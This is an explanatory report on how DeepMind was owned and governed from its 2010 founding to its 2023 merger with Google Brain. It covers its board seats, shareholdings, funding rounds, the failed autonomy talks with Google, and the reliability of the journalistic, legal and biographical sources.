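# How DeepMind was governed before its absorption into Google: ownership, boards, safety agreements and the sources for them

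## What was DeepMind, and when did it become part of Google?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Google bought the company in January 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an in-house research team, to form Google DeepMind. For much of the time between the purchase and the merger, DeepMind's leaders were asking their owner for more independence, but they did not get the structure they wanted.

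Outside the industry the lab is best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper.

### The founders and their aim

Hassabis was a master-level chess player by age 13 and later took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He met Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, at the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. Suleyman had known Hassabis since childhood and had dropped out of university.

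Hassabis led the lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive during a restructuring (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company (AFP in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day management. Legg is still at Google DeepMind as chief AGI scientist, and Suleyman now heads Microsoft's AI business.

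In 2010 DeepMind's founders were aiming for general AI, which many people then thought of as science fiction, decades away, as Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The founders planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Following this plan, their early experiments had a single program learn a range of old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with no built-in knowledge of the rules, because a method that could learn many games unaided had some claim to be general. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reported that Hassabis said at an event in London that the founders "planned for success even back in 2010", when nothing worked.

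Planning for success meant thinking about who would control AGI once it existed. A system that could do any intellectual task could do research, write software and devise strategies, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. Whoever controlled it would decide how fast to develop it, how long to test it, whether to release it and to whom. People who think AGI is dangerous tend to fear either that it might pursue goals nobody intended, or that it might do exactly what its owner wants and so give that owner power over everyone else. Good engineering may reduce the first danger, provided that someone with the authority to stop the work is willing to do so, but it does nothing about the second.

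DeepMind's founders reportedly had the second danger in mind. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report that the founders had looked at a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, reasoning that no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, so its account of the founders' thinking is second-hand, but it fits what Hassabis has since said in public. At the London event that Ahmed covered, he said that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered more than the commercial race, and that the people who make it should not all come from one small part of the United States.

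Hassabis has also made the opposing case, arguing in his 2023 note to staff that building general AI safely required more speed, closer collaboration, simpler decision-making and Google's computing power. An independent lab that cannot pay for computers may have little influence over how anyone builds AGI. The company published the note on the day of the merger, so it is good evidence for the official reasons but rather poor evidence for what Hassabis privately thought of the outcome.

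### Purchase and merger

When people write that Google "absorbed" DeepMind, they may mean either the purchase of 2014 or the merger of 2023.

Hustad's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reports that Google confirmed the purchase on Sunday 26 January 2014 and was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. A Google spokeswoman also confirmed the purchase to AFP the next day but declined to add anything. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), put the price at between $400 million and $500 million, based on other press reports; some later accounts give $650 million. After the sale, the lab stayed in London and Hassabis continued to run it.

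DeepMind merged with Google's Brain team on 20 April 2023. Until then, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had run them as two large, separate AI research groups. The Brain team, based in California, dated from 2011 and had produced widely used tools such as the TensorFlow software library. Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis announced the merger in *Google DeepMind*, with Hassabis as chief executive of the new unit. Pichai made Jeff Dean of Google chief scientist to both the new unit and Google Research, reporting directly to Pichai. The first big joint project was to be a series of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and Pichai expected the unit's research to power Google's next products. Reporting for Bloomberg, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race, which had intensified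 after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year after the merger, Pichai announced further consolidation in Google's *Building for our AI future*.

Google owned DeepMind from January 2014 but did not absorb it until the merger in April 2023. For years after the purchase, Google and DeepMind disputed how much freedom the lab should have to choose its research, hire its own people and publish what it liked, and whether Google could take that freedom back. The Journal reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that negotiations for a more autonomous structure had ended, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review the lab's work. This report covers DeepMind's governance up to the merger because the dispute over autonomy took place after the purchase.

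The legal company continued to exist after both the purchase and the 2023 merger. Companies House, the UK company register, still listed DeepMind Technologies Limited as active in January 2025. The company was registered on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and took its present name on 15 November, which may be why published histories differ over the founding date. The register lists no other former name, so "Google DeepMind", which the lab used for about two years after the purchase and has used again since 2023, is a trading name. Its use in a 2015 article does not refer to the merger.

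### Owners, directors, managers and advisers

Much of the confusion in accounts of DeepMind comes from running together four positions that UK company law and ordinary practice keep apart.

A company's shareholders own it and have the final say over who runs it, but they do not run it themselves. Under the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, the default rules for a company that does not write its own, the directors manage the business and may use all the company's powers. The shareholders can order the directors to take or refrain from a particular step by special resolution, which needs three-quarters of the votes, but this cannot undo what the directors have already done. They can also dismiss a director by ordinary resolution, as the Insolvency Service's *Model articles of association* explains. An ordinary resolution needs only a simple majority.

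The people listed at Companies House as directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited form its statutory board and hold legal authority over the company. They need the shareholders' approval only in certain cases. According to guidance from Queen Mary University of London, this requirement can come from the law, the company's articles, or a separate shareholders' agreement that reserves some matters for the shareholders. Reserved matters are one way for an investor to get a veto without running the company. An investor may also nominate a director. According to the Insolvency Service's *Part 8 Directors, their duties and powers*, a nominee director may take the nominator's interests into account but must still act in the best interests of the company.

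A manager runs the company from day to day on authority delegated by the directors. One person can be both manager and director, as is common in small companies, but a job title alone does not show whether someone is a director. Since 2023, "Chief executive of Google DeepMind" has meant the head of a unit within a much larger group. Similarly, Hassabis's new title of chair does not establish that he chairs a board, and the AFP report does not mention one that he chairs.

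Advisers cannot block a company's decisions unless a contract or the company's articles give them that power, even if they are eminent and the company has promised to listen to them.

Suppose that DeepMind's chief executive wants to hold back a powerful system and the owner wants to release it. The chief executive can refuse as long as the directors agree, but the owner can pass a resolution ordering the directors to act, or replace them. A sole shareholder needs no one else's vote to do this. An outside ethics adviser can object but cannot stop the release. Under the default rules, then, a friendly statutory board could not by itself protect DeepMind's independence after January 2014. This is an inference from the general law, not a report of what anyone at DeepMind said, but it explains why the founders pursued contracts and unusual legal forms instead of seats on the existing board.

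The word "board" can also refer to several different bodies. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board when it bought the company, and in 2021 Hassabis described to employees an ethics board staffed mostly by Google. In 2023 he announced a Scientific Board, under Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the merged unit's research progress and direction. Alphabet also has a board of directors. Only the statutory board of DeepMind Technologies Limited has the legal powers of directors over that company.

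### Google and Alphabet

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google. Eighteen months later, on 10 August 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page announced Alphabet, a holding company, which exists to own other businesses (Lashinsky, 2015, *Why Google changed its name to Alphabet*). Alphabet took Google's place on the stock exchange, each Google share became an Alphabet share, and Google became a wholly owned subsidiary with Pichai as its chief executive.

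Page and Pichai's *2015 Founders' Letter* reprinted the announcement, in which Page described Alphabet as mostly a collection of companies, the largest being Google. Google would keep search, advertising, YouTube, Android and the other internet products. Businesses far from these, such as the longevity company Calico, would be separate companies under Alphabet, each with its own strong chief executive. In November 2015, Page told an audience in San Francisco that the arrangement would give engineers and scientists the independence they needed (Liedtke, 2015, *Google founder hopes Alphabet spells innovation*).

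This was an obvious opening for a laboratory that wanted distance from Google. A semi-independent "Alphabet company" would have its own chief executive, who would deal directly with Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin rather than through Google's management. But Page wrote that he and Brin would allocate capital among the businesses, make sure each had a great chief executive and decide what those chief executives earned. Alphabet would also still own the shares. Becoming an Alphabet company would therefore not have resolved the objection to a single corporation controlling AGI, and DeepMind's leaders made proposals in the following years that went further.

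It is unclear whether DeepMind was part of Google or separate from it in the new structure. Page did not mention DeepMind in his announcement. Pichai, writing as Google's chief executive in the same letter, presented AlphaGo's victory as a product of Google's long investment in AI. But according to Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023), the company reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its category for businesses outside Google, until the end of 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet moved them to its central corporate costs because DeepMind was working increasingly with the rest of the group. It announced this change before the merger and kept the merged Google DeepMind in the same category afterwards.

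The financial accounts are a poor guide to who controlled DeepMind. Read alone, they would suggest that DeepMind stood apart from Google for years and never quite joined it. But a reporting category is a way to show investors where costs fall, and it doesn't give a laboratory the right to refuse an instruction. In 2021, when DeepMind was still under "Other Bets", the Journal called it a Google unit and reported that Google had ended the talks on its autonomy.

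### Timeline, 2010 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2010 | The future DeepMind enters the Companies House register as Friars 2022 Limited |
| 15 November 2010 | The company takes the name DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms that it has bought DeepMind |
| 10 August 2015 | Larry Page announces Alphabet |
| 2015 | Talks begin on DeepMind leaving Google to become a separate Alphabet company, by later published accounts |
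| 2016 | The Independent Review Panel, an outside body, begins to review DeepMind's health work |
| October 2017 | DeepMind launches a research team on AI ethics |
| December 2019 | Suleyman announces that he will leave DeepMind for Google |
| April 2021 | Hassabis tells staff that the autonomy talks are over, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind |

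## Which sources tell us what happened inside DeepMind?

Most public knowledge of DeepMind's dealings with Google comes from journalists, whose sources usually had a stake in the story. Probably only the founders, some senior executives at Google and Alphabet, and their lawyers sat through the negotiations. An account is more useful if readers can trace it to one of these people, or to a document one of them wrote at the time.

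### The company register

UK law requires companies to send Companies House the names of their directors and shareholders, their articles and their annual accounts, and makes it an offence to knowingly file false information. DeepMind's officers made these filings as events happened, years before anyone disputed the history. The filings' main weakness is that until March 2024 the registrar accepted most of them without checking.

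The register is good evidence of who had legal authority over DeepMind Technologies Limited on a given date. It is much less useful for studying the negotiations, because a company does not normally have to file commercial contracts with its owner, minutes of its board meetings or unsigned draft deals. If Google had written an ethics board's powers into DeepMind's articles, the company would have had to file the amended articles, but a private contract granting the same powers might not appear on the register at all. For unfiled documents like these, historians depend on people who saw them or heard about them.

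### Reporters and unnamed insiders

Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) is the earliest detailed account of how DeepMind tried to limit Google's control. He wrote it for *1843*, a sister magazine of *The Economist*, and drew on 25 sources, including current and former employees and investors. Most spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the company, and some researchers cited strict non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis turned down several requests for an interview.

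The figure of 25 covers the whole article, which also discusses Hassabis's student Go tournaments and the cooling of Google's data centres. Hodson cited one "person familiar with the transaction" for the existence and terms of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract said to give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. A different source, close to both companies, told him that all three founders sat on that board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

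The witnesses Hodson named mostly talked about other things. Charles Matthews, who ran the Go tournament, described Hassabis as a student, and Ben Faulkner, a former operations manager, described Hassabis's appeal to recruits. Julian Huppert defended the Independent Review Panel, which he led. Hodson also had material on DeepMind's health work from Freedom of Information requests. UK freedom of information law covers public bodies such as hospitals, so it can reveal DeepMind's dealings with the health service but not its private contracts with Google.

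Hodson's sources spoke when Google had recently taken over DeepMind's health team, angering some of its staff, and when the founders and early employees would soon be able to leave with the money they had earned from the sale. An insider who had helped win safeguards from Google might want them to look strong, while one who resented the takeover of the health team might want them to look weak. Few of these people would have talked without anonymity, but it means that readers must guess each source's position and motives from only a phrase or two of description.

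The article does not mention Project Mario, DeepMind's code name for the talks on becoming a separate Alphabet company. According to later accounts, those talks were still going on when Hodson was reporting. Perhaps none of his 25 sources knew about them, or those who did kept quiet, or he heard about the talks but could not confirm them. An event's omission from even a well-sourced article is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen.

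Parmy Olson reported the end of the talks in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Hassabis had announced the outcome to staff, so many employees could have confirmed it to her, but far fewer could have described the bargaining. Those who had hoped for independence had also just lost, so they no longer had a negotiation to protect by staying silent.

Olson returned to the subject in *Supremacy* (2024), a book about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, and between Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She had more space there, and three more years in which people could leave the company and feel freer to talk, but DeepMind's governance is only one part of the book. *The Infinity Man*, a review of a later book on DeepMind in the newsletter The Chip Letter, called *Supremacy* a great read with a compelling narrative of the race between the two laboratories.

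Cade Metz covered artificial intelligence for Wired and then for the New York Times. His *Genius Makers* is a history of the researchers who brought neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, into the big technology companies. It devotes much of its space to Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for Google, and so covers DeepMind partly from the buyer's side, which few other accounts do. The Chip Letter described it as more detailed and somewhat more balanced than the newest book on DeepMind, but harder to read and now out of date. It was published in March 2021, too early to include the outcome of the independence talks.

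*Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise, Grant and colleagues, New York Times, December 2023) describes how quarrels among a few rich men shaped the AI industry. It covers the sale of DeepMind and the falling-out between Elon Musk and Larry Page over the dangers of AI. DeepMind's founders are secondary characters, and several of the main ones had become competitors by the time it was published. OpenAI and Google were fighting over the chatbot market and Musk had started his own AI company, so people who told reporters about the events of 2014 were also describing current rivals.

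### Suleyman's own account

Mustafa Suleyman is the only one of DeepMind's three founders to have written a book that covers its governance. *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, includes his recollections of trying to change how Google governed the company. He was present for much of what he describes. His account is also easier to assess than an anonymous one, because readers know his job, his allies and his disappointments.

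Mustafa Suleyman had his own interests in the story. His book, *The Coming Wave*, argues that governments and companies must contain powerful technologies, and he uses DeepMind's failed attempts at self-governance as an example. When it came out, he was also running Inflection AI, a competitor of Google that he had founded with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. He was writing from memory about talks that had ended badly for his side, and the book, a general one, covers them only briefly.

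### Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*

Hassabis refused to talk to Hodson but spent more than thirty hours talking to Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026. Colossus magazine and the Wall Street Journal printed excerpts.

The publisher, Penguin, advertised "hundreds of hours of interviews", which can mislead readers about Mallaby's access to Hassabis because the figure includes interviews with Hassabis's inner circle, detractors and rivals. At a launch event, Mallaby said he lost count of his time with Hassabis after thirty hours and thought the total might be 35, according to a transcript published by CFR. That is about an hour a month over the three years of access that Penguin mentions. He also spoke to around a hundred other people inside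 and outside DeepMind, including Hoffman and Suleyman, whom CFR called the "estranged cofounder" in its announcement of the book. Mallaby did not interview Altman, but he spoke to people who had worked with him.

Mallaby also used internal DeepMind documents. These may be his most valuable evidence, since a memo written in 2016 cannot have been influenced by hindsight from 2024. But whoever supplied the documents could choose which ones he saw, and a draft proposal is evidence of what DeepMind wanted, which may differ from what Google accepted. The book has forty pages of references, according to the East Carolina University library catalog, so readers can trace at least some of its claims to their sources.

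Hassabis, Mallaby's main source, was chief executive of Google DeepMind and reported to Pichai throughout the interviews, so he had good reason to avoid reopening a dispute with his employer. Mallaby told the CFR audience that he had written a chapter about Hassabis's long attempt to get DeepMind out of Google, and that Hassabis "didn't like it when I wrote about that".

Suleyman's incentives were partly the opposite. He had left on poor terms and was running Microsoft's AI business by 2024, so he could be franker about Google. He also had reason to claim credit for the campaign for safeguards. *Book review*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, interprets him as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The reviewer had been unenthusiastic about *The Coming Wave* but thought much better of Suleyman after reading Mallaby.

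It is useful that the two founders have fallen out, because each has some reason to correct the other's account. But both look better if they fought hard to keep AGI out of the hands of a single corporation, and Google's executives might tell the story differently. Neither Mallaby's remarks at the launch nor CFR's announcement names anyone who negotiated for Google among his interviewees. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the text, saying that both sides gained from the sale but Mallaby goes into much more detail about what Hassabis gained and gave up.

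### Was Mallaby too close to Hassabis?

Reviewers have mostly admired Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Digitopoly's review described insider accounts this rich as rare, and The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know What They Are Doing* praised Mallaby's honesty. Penguin's page for the book quotes glowing lines from the Financial Times, the Times and The Economist, but publishers choose such quotes to sell books, and Mallaby worked at The Economist for thirteen years.

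The Chip Letter raised the sharpest doubts about Mallaby's independence. Its reviewer suspected that he had become "a little too close to his subject" during interviews that seemed to take place mostly in a cosy pub near Hassabis's home. The reviewer also argued that the portrait was plainly meant to reassure readers that Hassabis would be a safer person than Musk or Altman to reach AGI first. That comparison is bound to be lopsided, because Mallaby spent thirty hours with Hassabis and none with at least one of the others. Yet the reviewer said the book was "no hagiography", citing its painstaking account of how Google and DeepMind let OpenAI take the lead in language models.

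In *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis*, a review for India's Business Standard, Datta thought the book could be called definitive but found that Mallaby struggled to stay neutral on the ethics of AI. Datta also thought Mallaby was sympathetic to Suleyman, whose abrasive style, in Datta's view, had opened big rifts inside DeepMind. If both reviewers are right, Mallaby was generous to both of the founders he relied on most. For a history of DeepMind's governance, that may matter more than favouring Hassabis alone, since the two men were on the same side against Google.

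The *Book review* on LessWrong found most of Mallaby's book carefully researched, apart from slips such as giving an Oxford institute the name of a different organisation. But the reviewer could not tell whether one claim, about competition between the United States and China, was Mallaby's own view or Hassabis's. Biographers who work from long interviews often narrate events from their subject's point of view, as Mallaby does when describing Hassabis's anger at the founding of OpenAI. Readers may mistake one man's recollection, written this way, for something the biographer has established.

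Mallaby told David Rubenstein, who chairs CFR, that Hassabis had seen the book in advance. Mallaby lets his subjects read and comment on the text but does not promise "to change a comma", a practice he began with his biography of Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. A long and frank discussion follows, and Hassabis came out of his "reasonably happy". Hassabis evidently had no veto, since the chapter on leaving Google stayed in the book even though he disliked it. He could still have influenced the wording elsewhere, and Mallaby did not tell the audience what, if anything, he had changed in response.

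At the same event, Mallaby himself raised the worry that he might have "swallowed some story" from Hassabis about caring for safety. He answered it with an anecdote about a friend, a publisher with no technical training, who met Hassabis at a children's birthday party and explained to him how he ought to build AI. Hassabis politely told the friend it was a very good idea. The anecdote is evidence of Hassabis's good manners, but it has no bearing on how accurately he recalls a negotiation with Google.

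### The record of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned their charitable mission. The lawsuit made many private emails public, some through court filings and some because OpenAI published them in its own defence. The case reached trial in 2026, which added testimony that, unlike any other source on DeepMind, was given under oath and open to cross-examination.

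Musk had some direct knowledge of DeepMind. He had invested in it, tried to buy it and, according to Mallaby, attended a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX with Hoffman. But most of the people in the emails were outsiders and competitors. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that he and a colleague shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Although the email is strong evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind, it is very poor evidence of what Hassabis intended or had agreed with Google.

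The emails came out in a lawsuit about promises made at OpenAI, and neither Google nor DeepMind was a party. Each side in a lawsuit discloses what helps its case or what the court compels. The lawyers had little reason to establish the terms on which Google bought DeepMind or why the independence talks failed, and a witness asked about DeepMind in passing would not have had to support the answer with documents.

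### Overlap between the accounts

These sources are not fully independent. Olson wrote both the Journal's report and *Supremacy*, and Metz wrote *Genius Makers* and co-wrote the Times article. Suleyman wrote one account and gave interviews for another. Hoffman, who spoke to Mallaby, was Suleyman's business partner. Mallaby discussed the lawsuit's emails at his book launch, so his book may agree with the court record only because he had read it. Excerpts from the book are not separate evidence for its claims.

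Anonymity makes the overlap harder to assess, because outsiders can't rule out that the person who told Hodson about the Review Agreement in 2019 also talked to Olson in 2021 and to Mallaby later. Three accounts that agree about a meeting might come from three people who attended it, or from one person who described it three times.

It helps that the witnesses in these accounts spoke at different times. Hodson's sources spoke before the outcome was known, so they could not tailor their memories to it, though they may have hoped to influence it. Mallaby's witnesses knew that the talks had failed, that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind for a time and that Google had merged its two laboratories. Digitopoly described Mallaby's book as on the boundary between history and journalism, particularly for the 2020s, because the events were still too recent for hindsight. The last part of the independence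 talks took place in that period.

| Source | Date | Access | Witnesses | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies House filings | 2010 onwards | Official documents that the company filed | Named officers | Directors, shareholders, articles and accounts |
| Hodson, 1843 | 2019 | 25 sources and Freedom of Information material; no interview with Hassabis | Mostly anonymous | Founding, sale, Review Agreement, health work |
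| Metz, *Genius Makers* | March 2021 | Years of reporting on AI researchers and companies | Many named | Founding, sale and research up to about 2020 |
| Olson, Wall Street Journal | May 2021 | People familiar with DeepMind's plans | Mostly anonymous | Independence talks and their end |
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | September 2023 | First-hand memory | Suleyman himself | His attempts to change DeepMind's governance |
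| Metz and colleagues, New York Times | December 2023 | Joint reporting on the AI industry | Named and anonymous | Sale, Musk's quarrel with Page, founding of OpenAI |
| Olson, *Supremacy* | September 2024 | Further reporting on DeepMind and OpenAI | Named and anonymous | Rivalry between the two laboratories |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | March 2026 | Over thirty hours with Hassabis, about a hundred other people, internal documents | Hassabis, Suleyman and Hoffman named, among others | Hassabis's life and DeepMind from its founding to the mid-2020s |
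| *Musk v. OpenAI* record | 2024 to 2026 | Private emails and sworn testimony | Named, mostly rivals of DeepMind | How Musk and OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind |

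## Who owned DeepMind and who sat on its statutory board?

Until January 2014 DeepMind belonged to its founders and outside investors, and nobody held a majority of the shares. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, was the largest shareholder, with about 27%. The three founders together held about 31%. When Google took over on 24 January 2014, all six directors resigned and Google's nominees replaced them. No founder has sat on the statutory board since.

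### From Friars 2022 to DeepMind

The company that became DeepMind began in September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited. Its only director was Tom Pickthorn, a solicitor in Cambridge, and its company secretary was a secretarial firm at the same address. Judging by its name and officers, it appears to have been a shelf company, which lawyers register in advance so that a client can take it over quickly.

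According to Companies House, Pickthorn resigned on 7 December, three weeks after the change of name. Hassabis, who gave his occupation as neuroscientist, became the sole director that day, and Suleyman became company secretary, a post that involves handling filings and records but carries no vote on the board. The next day the registered office moved from Cambridge to Glengall Road in south-east London. Two weeks later the company divided its shares into smaller units and issued new ones, as a start-up might before selling a stake to investors.

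Only one of DeepMind's three founders was a director during its first year. Suleyman and Legg joined the board in December 2011.

### How Hassabis approached Thiel

Hassabis got his first large investment, about $2.25 million from Thiel, after a conversation about chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which summarizes a New York Times report, describes how he approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's home. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he had planned a remark about it. He told Thiel that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both pieces have the same nominal value. Hassabis said he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year". Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day, and later invested.

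The story comes from Hassabis, and DeepMind has used it in its own publicity, including the podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*. The amount invested is better documented. Hodson reported that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, which was worth about $2.25 million at the exchange rate of early 2011. DeepMind's accounts show that shareholders had paid in £1,986,814 by September 2011, which is consistent with Hodson's total.

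Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought nobody could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley. Hassabis persuaded him to let DeepMind stay in London. He has since told a London audience that he wanted to stay because American companies were overlooking British talent and he expected to "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years" (Fortune, 2026).

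It is less clear why Hassabis chose Thiel. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Hassabis had never explained it, but that Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did. In 2009 Thiel had told the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the point at which machines far outstrip human intelligence, taking too long to arrive. Thiel, DeepMind's largest outside shareholder, therefore wanted AGI sooner, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he asked for limits on how the company might use it.

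### Seats on the board

Thiel's fund received a board seat along with its shares. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and David Gammon both became directors on 23 February 2011, two days before DeepMind issued the new shares. Gammon's entry in the register gives no occupation and lists DeepMind's own office in Russell Square as his address, so it does not show whether he represented an investor.

| Period | Directors | Founders' seats |
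|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | 1 of 1 |
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis, Nosek, Gammon | 1 of 3 |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Suleyman, Legg, Nosek, Jaan Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | The same five and Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |
| 24 January 2014 to 16 November 2015 | Kenneth Yi, Daniel Brunton, Graham Law | 0 of 3 |
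| 16 November 2015 to 7 June 2016 | Yi, Brunton, Ronan Harris | 0 of 3 |
| 7 June 2016 to 25 October 2022 | Yi, Harris | 0 of 2 |
| 25 October to 29 December 2022 | Yi | 0 of 1 |
| From 29 December 2022 | Yi, Valentine Bohan | 0 of 2 |

Tallinn, an Estonian investor who had helped develop Skype, joined the board on 23 December 2011, five days before another share issue. Swanson, an American executive living in Britain, joined three days before the share issue of 14 June 2013. The timing suggests that DeepMind negotiated board seats with its investors in each round, though Swanson, like Gammon, gave DeepMind's office as his address.

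According to the register, the founders had a board majority only in the first weeks, when Hassabis was the sole director, and for the eighteen months after Suleyman and Legg joined. For ten months of 2011 Hassabis was one of three directors, and from June 2013 until the sale the founders had exactly half the seats. This contradicts a DeepMind spokesperson's statement to Business Insider that "the founders always held a board majority".

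The spokesperson may have been counting votes or allies rather than seats. A company's articles can give some directors extra votes, or give the chair a casting vote in a tie, and either rule could have let the founders win a vote with three of the six seats. The founders may also have regarded Gammon as an ally. These are guesses, and even if they are right, the founders' control of the board before the sale was narrower than the spokesperson implied.

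Board seats did not closely match shareholdings. Tallinn later wrote, in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. Founders Fund had about 27 times as much but, as far as the register shows, the same number of directors.

### Three funding rounds

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, known as series A, B and C, and sell new shares at a higher price each time if the company is doing well. DeepMind's annual returns list its shares and shareholders each September, so we can trace the first two rounds fairly closely and the third roughly.

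DeepMind's 2011 annual return shows 6,383,752 shares in issue after series A. Founders Fund III, LP, one of Founders Fund's investment partnerships, held 1,799,861 of them, or 28%. The investors' shares had an original price of £0.5714, which valued the whole company at about £3.6 million. At that price the partnership's shares would have cost just over £1 million, about £370,000 less than the £1.4 million Thiel reportedly invested. The rest may have come through another of his investment vehicles, since Founders Fund held its DeepMind shares through more than one by 2014.

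A year later the share price had risen sixfold. DeepMind's 2012 annual return gives a price of £3.5237 for each of the newer investors' shares and a total of 10,582,346 shares, which implies a company value of about £37 million. Most of the new shares were issued on 28 December 2011, and several smaller issues followed between January and March 2012. DeepMind could have raised up to £14.8 million by selling all the shares it added that year at the new price, though employees may have received some for less. That estimate is consistent with the £13.7 million the company had in the bank at the end of 2012.

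DeepMind issued more shares in March, April, June and December 2013. Their price is uncertain, but the company's cash rose by £18.3 million over the year despite a loss, so it must have raised considerably more than that. Tallinn's comment helps to identify the investors. He said his fund stayed out of series A and bought into series B and C, correcting a post that had implied he was one of DeepMind's original backers.

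The investors could convert their shares into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares they would get for each one was, in effect, its original purchase price divided by a "conversion price". In the 2012 return both prices were £3.5237, so one investor share would become one ordinary share. Terms like these usually protect investors if the company's value later falls. If the conversion price dropped to half the purchase price, for instance, each investor share would become two ordinary shares, and the founders' percentage would shrink.

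### Who held the shares when Google bought them?

The best-known figures come from a Business Insider analysis of the register, which Pulse republished as *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The percentages below are based on a total of 16,406,358 shares.

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
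| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

The article's opening sentence claims that Thiel's company, Founders Fund, owned more shares than "all three" of the founders. It owned more than each founder separately, but the three together had 5,039,683 shares, 549,196 more than Founders Fund. The article gives the individual figures but does not add them up.

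Founders Fund was DeepMind's largest shareholder, although City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* called both it and Musk's trust small investors when the sale became public. That description might fit Musk's 3% stake.

Hassabis held 21% of DeepMind's shares in September 2012, when he had 2,222,500 ordinary shares, and still held 21% at the sale. If he had acquired no more shares, later issues would have cut his stake to under 14%. The source of the extra shares is unclear. He may have received share options, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, or some other award.

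If each share carried one vote, neither Founders Fund nor the founders could dismiss a director without other shareholders' support. But Founders Fund alone, or the founders voting together, could block a change to the company's articles, because that requires a special resolution, which anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can block.

Before the sale, the founders could therefore block a change to the company's constitution, but to keep a majority of the board they needed either other shareholders' support or articles that guaranteed their seats. The articles may also have required the investors' consent for some decisions, in which case Founders Fund could block more than its percentage of the shares suggests.

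### Did DeepMind need to sell?

DeepMind was in no danger of running out of money when it sold itself to Google. Its 2013 balance sheet shows £31,986,975 in the bank on 31 December, 24 days before the directors resigned, and only £1.1 million of debt due within a year. Its net current assets (cash plus money owed to it, minus those short-term debts) were £31.8 million.

The company had been growing quickly. At the end of September 2011 it had £1.85 million in cash and had lost £293,373 since it was founded. Its cash had reached £13.7 million by the end of 2012 and more than doubled during 2013.

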